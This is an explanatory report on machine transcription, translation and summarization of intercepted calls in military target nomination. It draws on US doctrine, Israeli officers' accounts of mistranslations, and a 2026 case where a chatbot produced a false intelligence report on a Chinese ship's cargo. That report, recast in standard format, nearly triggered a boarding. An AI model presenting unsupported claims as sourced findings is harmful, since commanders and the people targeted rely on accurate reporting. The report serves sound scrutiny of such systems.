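# Machine-generated summaries of intercepted conversations in target nomination

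## From intercepted call to target nomination

Armed forces and intelligence services record far more telephone calls than their linguists can listen to. Some now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to transcribe the recordings, translate them and summarize them in a few lines. An analyst deciding whether to propose a person or a building for attack may read that summary and never hear the call. Whether the analyst can safely rely on it depends on how the call was processed and whether anyone can still go back to the recording.

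An intercept is a private communication that an intelligence service has captured, here mostly a phone call or a voice message. The source audio is the original recording. It can be the basis for four kinds of text. A transcript gives the speakers' words in the original language. A translation puts them into another language, sentence by sentence. A gist is a short account that a human linguist writes instead of a full translation. A machine summary is a short account that a language model generates of what the speakers said in one or more intercepts.

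A gist and a machine summary can look identical on the page, but they are made from different source material. *Trade Jargon* (2003), a glossary from SIDToday, an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), defines a gist as a linguist's English summary of a conversation. The linguist listened to the call through headphones ("ears" in the agency's slang), whereas a language model usually works from text that other software has produced.

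### From sound to summary

In an example invented for this report, one man tells another on an intercepted call, "They say Khaled might bring the thing tomorrow, if the road is open." The analyst will eventually read, "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow." All later details about Khaled are also invented.

Collection turns a radio or network signal into an audio file, together with the phone numbers, the time and often the position of the handsets. The record already lacks what the two men could see, what they said to each other in person the day before, and any call that the service failed to pick up. The service then stores the file among a great many others. Earlier calls by the same men may survive there, but as separate items that someone has to look for. If one of the men had asked Khaled for a car battery in a call two days earlier, a linguist who had followed both calls would have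 a good idea what "the thing" was. At this stage, anyone who has access to the store and understands the dialect can still play the recording.

A person or program must then choose which recordings deserve attention. NSA linguists "scanned" recordings, which according to SIDToday meant listening quickly to decide whether each one merited transcription. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that too much is collected over Gaza to sort by hand, and that AI is typically used at this stage. Analysts don't see the calls that the filter passes over, perhaps including the one about the battery.

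Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, usually with time stamps and sometimes with speaker labels. The labels are guesses, and they get worse when two people talk at once. The transcript leaves out tone, pauses, laughter and background noise. The remark about Khaled would read the same whether it was a confident tip or a weary joke about a man who never turns up. Human transcribers had ways of passing on their doubts. In SIDToday's examples, a linguist complains of a "read of 2", a recording in which only a word here and there is audible, and "ui fem" stands for an unidentified woman. Recognition software can compute a confidence score for each word, but the plain text passed to the next step may not include it.

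A human or machine translator then turns the transcript into text in the analyst's language. When a word has two senses, the translator has to pick one, so the translation loses the other, along with most of the dialect. An analyst who reads only English needs a linguist to check the translation against the transcript or the audio. Some newer models translate foreign speech directly into English text, so there may be no transcript to check.

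In the summarization step, a model receives a translation, or a batch of them, with an instruction such as "state the main points in two sentences", and produces the machine summary. This step is meant to discard material, so losing some words is not in itself an error. It is also the easiest step to check, since anyone who can open the translation can see if, for example, "might" has become "will". Catching a mishearing from an earlier step requires someone who knows the language and has the recording. Engineers call this arrangement, in which each model works on the previous model's output, a cascade.

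An NSA article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, a collection of leaked documents, describes the agency's older procedure. Linguists produced a full text, a gist or a translation, and a senior linguist who knew the target's language, slang and culture checked it before it went further. The article lists errors that made such checks necessary, including a "bomb" that was really a water "pump", a newly discovered militia that had disbanded decades before, and an "unknown location" that was really a curse word. These errors occurred without a language model, and a model that takes over the linguist's work has to interpret the same difficult material.

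### How a language model writes the summary

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, each token being a word or a fragment of a word. Software splits the instruction and the translated call into tokens, and the model uses them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If x is the call and the instruction, and y1, y2, y3 are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2), and so on to the last token. The probabilities come from training, in which engineers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, and then adjust them further towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. After the word "Khaled", for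 example, both "will" and "might" are grammatical. The "might" in the call makes "might" more likely in the summary, while the patterns of crisp report prose that the model learned in training make "will" more likely.

This procedure produces fluent sentences even when they are false. A sentence reads smoothly when it resembles the training text, and "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow" does so whether or not anyone said it. Current models often keep to their source, but unless engineers add a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the recording. A linguist who struggles with a passage tends to leave a gap, a question mark or a clumsy phrase, but a model's wrong summary can read as smoothly as a correct one, so the reader cannot tell them apart by style. Researchers call content that the source does not support a hallucination, and they call a summary faithful when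 the source supports everything in it. A faithful summary can still be wrong if the translation it summarizes is wrong.

### Five small edits

The summary's sentence about Khaled differs from the original in five ways. It omits "they say", so a rumour reads as fact and the reader has no reason to ask who "they" are. It changes "might" to "will" and drops the condition about the road. It also changes "bring" to "deliver" and "the thing" to "the item", which together suggest a consignment when the speaker may have meant a favour. An editor in a hurry would accept any one of these changes, and the last two are hardly errors.

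A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows the combined effect of the first three. If the people behind "they say" are right about Khaled's plans seven times in ten, a man who "might" come does so half the time, and the road is open seven days in ten, then the chance of a delivery tomorrow is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about one in four. An analyst who has only the summary has no reason to put the chance much below certainty.

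The summary also changes the analyst's picture of Khaled. An analyst who heard the call could conclude that a man may turn up with an unnamed object, which is a reason to listen to more calls. Reading the summary instead could lead the analyst to conclude that Khaled is a courier with a delivery due tomorrow, which gives him a role in an organisation and sets a deadline for the analyst.

### Into the target file

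Public US doctrine describes in some detail what can happen next. The main texts are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which covers targeting as a whole, and *Target Development Standards* (2016), their instruction on building the case for each target. The instruction appeared online in late 2016 without explanation, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, and it does not govern lethal operations by the CIA. Newer editions have replaced both texts, so details may differ today.

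A target file is the collected evidence on a possible target, which reviewers read when they judge a nomination. The US version is the electronic target folder. For a person, it holds a name and identifier, a location (the last known country is enough to begin with), a physical description or other identifying information such as telephones and habits, and a statement of what the person does for the adversary. The summary about Khaled would contribute to that last statement, but someone first has to decide which Khaled it concerns. A linguist who knew the voices might be able to help, since a reader of the summary has only a common first name to go on.

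At this step, the summary and an identifier go into the file, usually without a direct way to trace them back to the call. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow audio files in the folder and require the folder to include material that does not fit the main database, such as tactical intelligence, so that reviewers can examine it. In their sample folder, on a fictional terrorist leader named John Doe, the source entry gives only a report's serial number, originator and date. If the report on Khaled contained only the machine summary, a reviewer who looked up the report would find the same summary and would have to ask the originator for the recording. Analysts also have to select a confidence level for each entry by hand. If they forget, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

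### Nomination, review and approval

A target nomination is a formal proposal that a person, place or object be approved for attack. US doctrine also uses the word "nomination" earlier in the process, for a "target development nomination", which proposes only that staff build up a folder on someone. The nomination for attack follows once that person is on a validated list. The machine summary probably has the most influence in the earlier phase, when an analyst takes the file and writes a sentence or two about Khaled's function. That description leaves out the wording of any single intercept.

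Staff then run an independent quality check on whether the folder meets the standards for content and documentation. The next step, vetting, is the one meant to catch a wrong characterisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as the part of target development that "assesses the accuracy of the supporting intelligence". The standard voters are the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They examine nine elements of the folder, including its sourcing, and each agency concurs, concurs with comments, does not concur, or abstains. They normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty candidates, and at most 48 hours for an expedited request.

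Vetting is probably the best chance for someone to go back to Khaled's actual words, because the NSA may hold the call and employs people who can understand it. But the vetting procedure does not require anyone to play a recording. An agency is supposed to abstain if it has no intelligence of its own to check the candidate against, and the NSA could well be in that position if a tactical unit made the intercept.

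Vetting is also less of a barrier than it sounds. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs let commanders skip it but advised against doing so. In the 2018 joint publication, they called it optional and reserved it for candidate targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use, reasoning that vetting everything would overload the agencies. The agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to attack. Targets that come up during an operation may go ahead on a less detailed description than planned ones.

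To validate the candidate, operations staff and a legal adviser then consider whether he fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They work from the folder, which already describes Khaled as a courier, so they mostly consider whether the force may attack a courier. Commands then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. For each target on that list, staff prepare a brief that summarises the folder, so the people who plan the strike may read a summary of a file that is itself based partly on a summary. Agencies vet a listed target again if his function seems to have changed significantly or if he has dropped off the list because the intelligence passed its cut-off date, neither of which would result from an error that was there from the start.

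Other forces organise this differently. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has a broader definition of a target than the American one, and the United States has entered a formal reservation to it. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Israel announced a directorate in 2019 to build a bank of targets, partly from intercepts, before a war starts.

### What evidence exists

There is little direct evidence of how well working systems perform. No outside study has measured one from end to end, and RUSI notes that in the Israeli case outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The indirect evidence includes officers' accounts to reporters and surviving records of older, human-made summaries that misled their readers. Researchers have also run benchmarks to test whether summaries match their sources, used corpora to study how hedges (words such as "might"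 and "they say") get lost, measured errors in chained systems, and tested links from a summary back to the audio. Finally, there are experiments on how people rely on machine output, and audits of similar tools in hospitals, police forces and courts. Each of these covers one part of the process from call to nomination.

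## What Israeli officers and officials have told reporters

Much of the public evidence on language software in a working targeting system comes from Israelis who have used it. Many of them served in or around Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch, which does work similar to the NSA's. Few gave their names, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has responded to some of the claims, usually in general terms.

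These officers and officials describe errors in translation, search and document sorting, but none describes a false machine summary. Their accounts are still relevant to summaries, because a model that summarizes a mistranslated call will include the mistake in its summary.

### The word for "payment"

The most specific account comes from the Associated Press. For *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They also reviewed internal company data and documents. The data showed that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence had risen to nearly 200 times its level shortly before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The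 military made heavy use of transcription tools, translation tools and OpenAI models, but the data did not show which OpenAI models it used.

An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. He said he searches the resulting text for terms and patterns, for instance to find a conversation between two people in a fifty-page document, or a passage in which people give each other directions. The military can then cross-check the results against its own targeting systems.

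One officer told the Associated Press that a machine once mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. He said the person checking the translation missed the error at first, and that it could have added people who were talking about payments to target lists. He said he happened to be there and caught it. He did not say that anyone had been added to a list, and the Associated Press did not connect the error with a strike.

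It is also unclear whether the checker had the recording, the Arabic transcript or only the Hebrew. A Hebrew sentence about a grip can make sense, so a reader would need the Arabic to see that the original word had another meaning.

Even if the software makes this mistake only occasionally, most search results for the weapon part can be false leads, because people talk about money far more often than about grenade launchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 calls out of 10,000 mention a payment and 5 mention the grip. If the software mistranslates "payment" as "grip" in one in ten of the payment calls, and gets every real mention of the grip right, a search for the grip returns 55 calls, 50 of which are about money.

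The officer said more broadly that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. This claim is stronger than the payment story but lacks details. A "targeting mistake" could be a wrong name on a list or a strike on the wrong person.

### The "finals" list and the extra step

The officer told the Associated Press in the same investigation that the system had misidentified high school students as potential militants. The error began with a spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, that appeared in several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza. The officer said the files contained nothing else against these people, and that the military could have flagged them by mistake if he had not noticed.

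This was another near miss, but it was easier to catch than the payment error. Someone who could read Arabic only had to look at the spreadsheet, and didn't need a good ear or knowledge of weapons.

Checking the source takes more effort for phone calls. A person's profile shows the time of an intercepted call and the names and numbers of those on it, but the user has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or even see a translated transcript. So recordings are available for at least some calls, but the Associated Press gave no figures for how often anyone plays them or how long the extra step takes.

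Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer, told the agency that a team of up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. The intelligence officer worried that young colleagues, some still under 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly. Mimran also thought some people would be afraid to go against the machine, a tendency that experimenters have studied as automation bias.

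### An arrest over "good morning"

In an older and better documented case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a mistranslated Facebook post before anyone caught the error. In October 2017 he posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in a West Bank settlement, with a colloquial Arabic "good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

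In *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), a police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Police would neither confirm nor deny that report, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). A Facebook engineering manager apologised for the translation error in a statement to Gizmodo for *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

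The statement did not explain the cause. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested several. The man had used a short form of a spoken greeting that means roughly "may God give them a good morning". Changing one letter produces a verb for slaughtering. Another commenter found that the greeting's verb also has a dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning", which nobody uses in conversation. These explanations are guesses, but each assumes that the software had been trained on too little everyday spoken Arabic.

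The photograph reinforced the translation error when it should have exposed it. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the police took the one in the picture as support for the threat in the caption. An analyst who looks for other intelligence to back up an intercept runs the same risk, because a wrong translation changes what the other evidence seems to mean.

Police found the mistake when they interrogated the man, but the target of an airstrike has no chance to explain himself first. The case involved a written post and 2017 software, so it is limited evidence of how accurately current models handle phone calls. It does show that a mistranslation from Arabic led Israeli officers to act against an innocent person, and the police and the software's maker are both on record about it.

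### Slang, code words and a missing label

Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found inaccuracies in some of the military's systems for processing Arabic, which failed to understand key slang words and phrases. According to two people, an audit of one language-processing tool found it less accurate than a human officer would have been. The newspaper gives no error rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. The accounts suggest that the military tested its tools and found some of them inaccurate, which is a different kind of evidence from one officer's memory of one bad translation.

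Code words were a separate problem. One person familiar with the work said Hamas operatives often used "batikh", or watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the system could not distinguish those calls from calls about fruit. Analysts who searched for the word would have to hear about "every watermelon in Gaza". This story seems to concern the earlier data-mining tools, and a current language model may do better with slang. But understanding a meaning that two people have agreed on privately still requires knowledge of the speakers or their earlier calls, as with "the thing" that Khaled might bring.

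The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the military's Arabic-language AI had trouble with slang and sometimes gave wrong answers. In *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) writes that the newspaper also linked some of Unit 8200's new technologies to mistaken identifications and civilian deaths in Gaza. Three newsrooms have heard about problems with machine-processed Arabic, which makes the basic claim hard to dismiss, though some of their anonymous sources could be the same people.

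The unit was also losing some of the people best placed to notice such errors. Three people told The Washington Post that it cut Arabic specialists in favour of engineers under Yossi Sariel, who commanded it from 2021 to 2024, and other intelligence leaders. One said that engineering and technical staff made up 60% of the unit by October 2023, double the share a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years.

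Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was. Without a label showing that a sentence came from machine translation, a commander would have no particular reason to ask a linguist to check it.

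### A language model trained on intercepts

Unit 8200 built its own language model to handle spoken Arabic dialects. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) described the project in a joint investigation with its Hebrew partner Local Call and The Guardian. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. One said that the unit had trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from Palestinians' intercepted communications. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, had said in a public lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, not the spoken dialects.

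The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. When +972 Magazine published its findings in March 2025, it was unclear whether anyone had deployed the model or how exactly the army would use it.

According to the sources, one main use would be to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the project as reservists, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. He warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. A wrong answer to that question would be harder to check than a bad summary of one call, because a reviewer could listen to every recording the model cited and still not know what it had overlooked. Training on dialect should help a model understand what people say, but it does not ensure that the model's answers stay within what they said,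 and there is no public measurement of whether this model's answers do.

Smaller models were already sorting intercepted material, transcribing conversations and translating them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew. As a result, commanders in the West Bank could read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres to supply it. They used the translations to choose suspects for arrest.

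This removes the linguist who, in the older procedure, interpreted a recording for its reader. The word "raw" is a little misleading, since a commander who reads a machine translation is reading the software's interpretation of the call. The accounts concern arrests in the West Bank, and they do not establish that officers who nominate people for airstrikes work the same way. The sources were less worried about accuracy than about the number of arrests the tools made possible. The IDF replied that professionals use such tools in a rigorous process meant to ensure "maximum accuracy", but did not address specific questions.

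### A month of stored calls

To check a translation against the audio, a reviewer needs a saved recording. In August 2025, The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had kept a large number of recordings of intercepted calls. The two outlets and Local Call drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

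The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had defined as suspects. In 2022, it began storing the calls of millions on Microsoft's servers, which let officers play back earlier conversations of someone who had only just attracted their interest. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the archive to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. One said that when officers planned a strike on someone in a crowded area, they also examined the calls of people nearby.

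According to the leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may belong to other units. If it were all phone calls, a thousand linguists working eight hours a day would need about 68 years to listen to it.

The unit typically kept calls for about a month, though it could keep them longer when needed. A month gives an analyst time to check a call before nominating someone. After that, an analyst can check the call again only if someone saved the recording. A machine summary copied into a target file could well remain there after the recording is deleted, and the sources did not say whether the unit automatically preserves intercepts that support a nomination.

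Microsoft at first said it had no information about the kind of data Unit 8200 stored. On 25 September 2025, after opening a review, it announced that it had found evidence supporting elements of the reporting and disabled some of the Israeli military's cloud storage and AI services, as Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. The IDF had said in August that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. After the cut-off, unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had backed up its data beforehand. Microsoft's finding supports the reporting on the archive but has no bearing on how well the calls were translated.

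### What the military says about review

In its most direct response to concerns about translation, the military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence, that analysts use to identify a target. According to the agency's shorter companion article, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the military said that a person who knows Arabic "is supposed to" check translations. Neither article specifies whether the reviewer listens to the recording, reads an Arabic transcript made by software, or reads only the Hebrew. Only listening to the recording would reveal a word that the speech recognition software got wrong but that still made sense in the transcript.

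The rule addresses the 2017 case well, since any Arabic speaker would have recognised the greeting, but it addresses the payment case less well, because someone was verifying that translation and still missed the error at first. A human did eventually catch it, but the officer said he was there by chance, so the same kind of check will sometimes fail.

The military also says that analysts, together with high-ranking officers, independently examine proposed targets, and that the tools make intelligence more accurate. It told the Associated Press that the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". That could be true, because software that finds a relevant call among millions can supply evidence that no linguist would have heard, including evidence that clears someone. The military has not published figures that would let outsiders test the claim.

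For *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, a program that rates how likely people are to be militants. According to an officer who used the program, the score draws partly on intercepted calls. Abraham reported that early in the war, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the program's choices, even though it knew that about 10% of those choices were errors. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man.

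That check could involve listening for whether a voice is male or female, which a source quoted by Common Dreams said does not take long. An officer who checks a target this way may play a recording without paying attention to what the speaker is saying. A log showing that someone had opened the audio would therefore not prove that anyone had compared it with a translation.

The IDF rejected this account in its *Response as Sent to the Guardian* (2024). It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that the "system" in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, a person looks at the target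 after the software does, but they differ on what that person examines. A tired officer may also spend only 20 seconds on an examination that a directive requires to be independent.

Practice probably also varied. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army at first required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all.

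### New testimony in 2026

The argument intensified again in September 2026 with the premiere of *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, announced their film as the testimony of those responsible for killing civilians in Gaza. It presents 24 anonymous members of the military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), and also draws on earlier investigations. Abraham also wrote the Lavender report, so the film adds witnesses but is not a fully separate source. Mottram (2026), in *NAZA review*, notes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the film false and biased and that the military issued a ten-page response.

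Security officials confirmed to Ben Kimon that the military uses various algorithms for "incrimination", the Israeli term for establishing that someone is a legitimate target. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which described only a database. But the officials insisted that at least two people take part before any strike. Intelligence staff develop the target, an intelligence officer approves it, and a commander in the operations branch then approves the attack, subject to the firing policy of the day.

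This resembles the sequence in American doctrine and leaves the same gap. The officials did not mention anyone replaying a call, and an approving officer can follow every step in good faith while relying on a mistranslation. In the opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026), who had contributed to the 2025 language-model investigation, argues that human approval reveals very little when people approve targets in seconds. He openly opposes the war, but his point about time holds regardless of his politics, because nobody can listen to a three-minute call in 20 seconds.

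### From an error to a strike

The testimony gives good reason to believe that machine translation has made harmless Arabic look like evidence, and that a human check can miss the error. But it does not show how often this happens, and the number of stories can't be used to estimate it. Officers can report only the mistakes that somebody noticed, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Those who talk to reporters are also more likely than their colleagues to be troubled by what they saw, which makes it look larger.

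Tracing a particular death to a particular error is harder still. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a car carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. Only Hijazi survived. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that other intelligence could have placed someone there, and that the error could have happened at any point, from faulty earlier information to hitting the wrong vehicle. A military spokesperson denied that AI played a part in the airstrike itself but refused to say whether it helped select the target. Nobody has said publicly whether an intercepted call was involved.

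## What is reported about the United States and Ukraine

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. None of the Israeli accounts describes a false report written by a language model.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Other outlets retold the story within hours, and some misreported who had found the error.

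### A report about a ship's cargo

The episode began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carries. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that this intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at the same headquarters. Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (2026) also says the intelligence came from there, but places the analyst at Special Operations Command without saying which part.

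The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest intelligence. The chatbot, in CNN's words as quoted by Raw Story, "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". It answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

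Commanders took the report seriously. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what followed. Two of the four sources said that armed service members were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and learned that the analyst had made it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

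The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered how it had been written. CNN's version therefore describes a mistake that both the author and the report's first readers missed, rather than one the author caught late.

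CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The published accounts don't explain what made officials look again. According to ynet, CNN asked both the Pentagon and the headquarters in Hawaii about the episode and got no reply. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a similar request. The story therefore rests on four anonymous sources, who agree on the main events.

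The cause of the chatbot's error is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, which may be right. But the chatbot could also have matched an ordinary machine part to a similar item on a list of controlled goods, or repeated a mistake in one of the documents it drew on. These errors would need different remedies, because an editor who compared the answer with its sources could catch an invented claim but not a mistake in the sources themselves.

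### What a standard format conceals

The case involved a boarding and a cargo manifest rather than an air strike and a phone call. The chatbot also had to combine several sources and draw a conclusion, which is closer to analysis than to summarizing. The signals intelligence it used might have included intercepted conversations, but nobody has said so. The case doesn't show how often a model misstates what a caller said.

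It is still relevant to machine summaries because of how the chatbot's answer was later presented. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers know that software wrote an answer in a chat window, but the same words under the usual headings of an intelligence report look like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence. Readers then have no particular reason to ask how the claim came about. Israeli commanders had a similar problem with reports that did not show whether a finding came from software or a person.

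The second use of AI, in which software put the chatbot's answer into report format, may have changed nothing of substance. If so, a check that compared the report with that answer would have passed the report.

Combining public records with intercepted communications may have made the report on the ship seem more authoritative. Readers tend to trust a claim more when both kinds of source support it. That is reasonable if two people reached the same conclusion separately, each from one kind of source. But if one model read both and combined them into a single account, the model could have produced the agreement itself. It is not public whether the report explained this.

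Officials caught the error, and the type of operation may have helped. A boarding takes time to set up, and the risk of a clash with China gave officials a strong reason to check. A suspected courier in a war zone would probably not get the same attention. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, and the military has no standardized joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. The sources gave no public details of the earlier errors, so it's hard to know how comparable they were.

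### Language models in American intelligence work

American intelligence agencies and their contractors were using machine translation and machine summaries well before this. Fortune (2023) reported that at the CIA-based office that follows foreign media, machine translation had largely replaced the people who transcribed taped broadcasts. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor used generative AI to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases in a 2019 operation called Sable Spear. Brian Drake, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, credited AI with making the work possible. These are useful precedents, but a man on an intercepted call is not speaking clearly to the public, as a broadcaster does, and cannot contest the evidence in court, as a defendant can.

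James O'Donnell's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (2025), in MIT Technology Review, gives the best account of military users. Marines on a Pacific deployment in 2024 used a chatbot-style tool from Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company. One captain used language models to translate and summarize foreign news, and another used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for commanders. Both spoke under their own names, and the second said the Marines still needed to validate the sources. Interpreting material and writing it up are the same two kinds of task that went wrong together in the case of the ship. The Marines' material was mostly public, though, so checking it could be as simple as opening a news article, whereas an intercepted call is harder to check.

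The Pentagon wants to use AI much more widely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. Schuler writes that it covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to a memo announcing the strategy, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN, three million civilian and military personnel are to get leading AI models "at all classification levels". Intercepts are normally classified, so an analyst who could once use a chatbot only on news articles may now be able to use one on the calls themselves.

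Pentagon principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and they make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgment. But CNN reports that different organisations have adopted different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. A person receiving a report from another command may not know which rules its author followed.

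### The war with Iran

The war that began in late February 2026 brought the first reports of large-scale use of a language model in American target selection. The model, Anthropic's Claude, ran inside Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, instead reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, enabling the US to hit more than 1,000 targets. Proposing a target is different from supplying coordinates for one that people have already chosen, and it is unclear from the reports which the model mostly did.

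According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes. He did not name the tools. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal, in a story excerpted by the AI Incident Database, that the command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The command declined to comment on specific systems. "Intelligence assessments" could include summaries of intercepted calls, but neither Cooper nor the unnamed sources mentioned them.

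*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI, after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The model in use may therefore have changed, so even a careful test of the system that ran in March might reveal little about the current one.

Military officials describe the purpose of these tools differently. According to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an unnamed Pentagon official said the effort was about helping troops come up with and identify targets more quickly, and so speed up strikes. Officials at Special Operations Command talked instead about giving troops more time to focus. The difference is important for summaries because an analyst who saves an hour on paperwork can spend part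 of it listening to calls, unless the command expects the analyst to use that hour to produce more targets.

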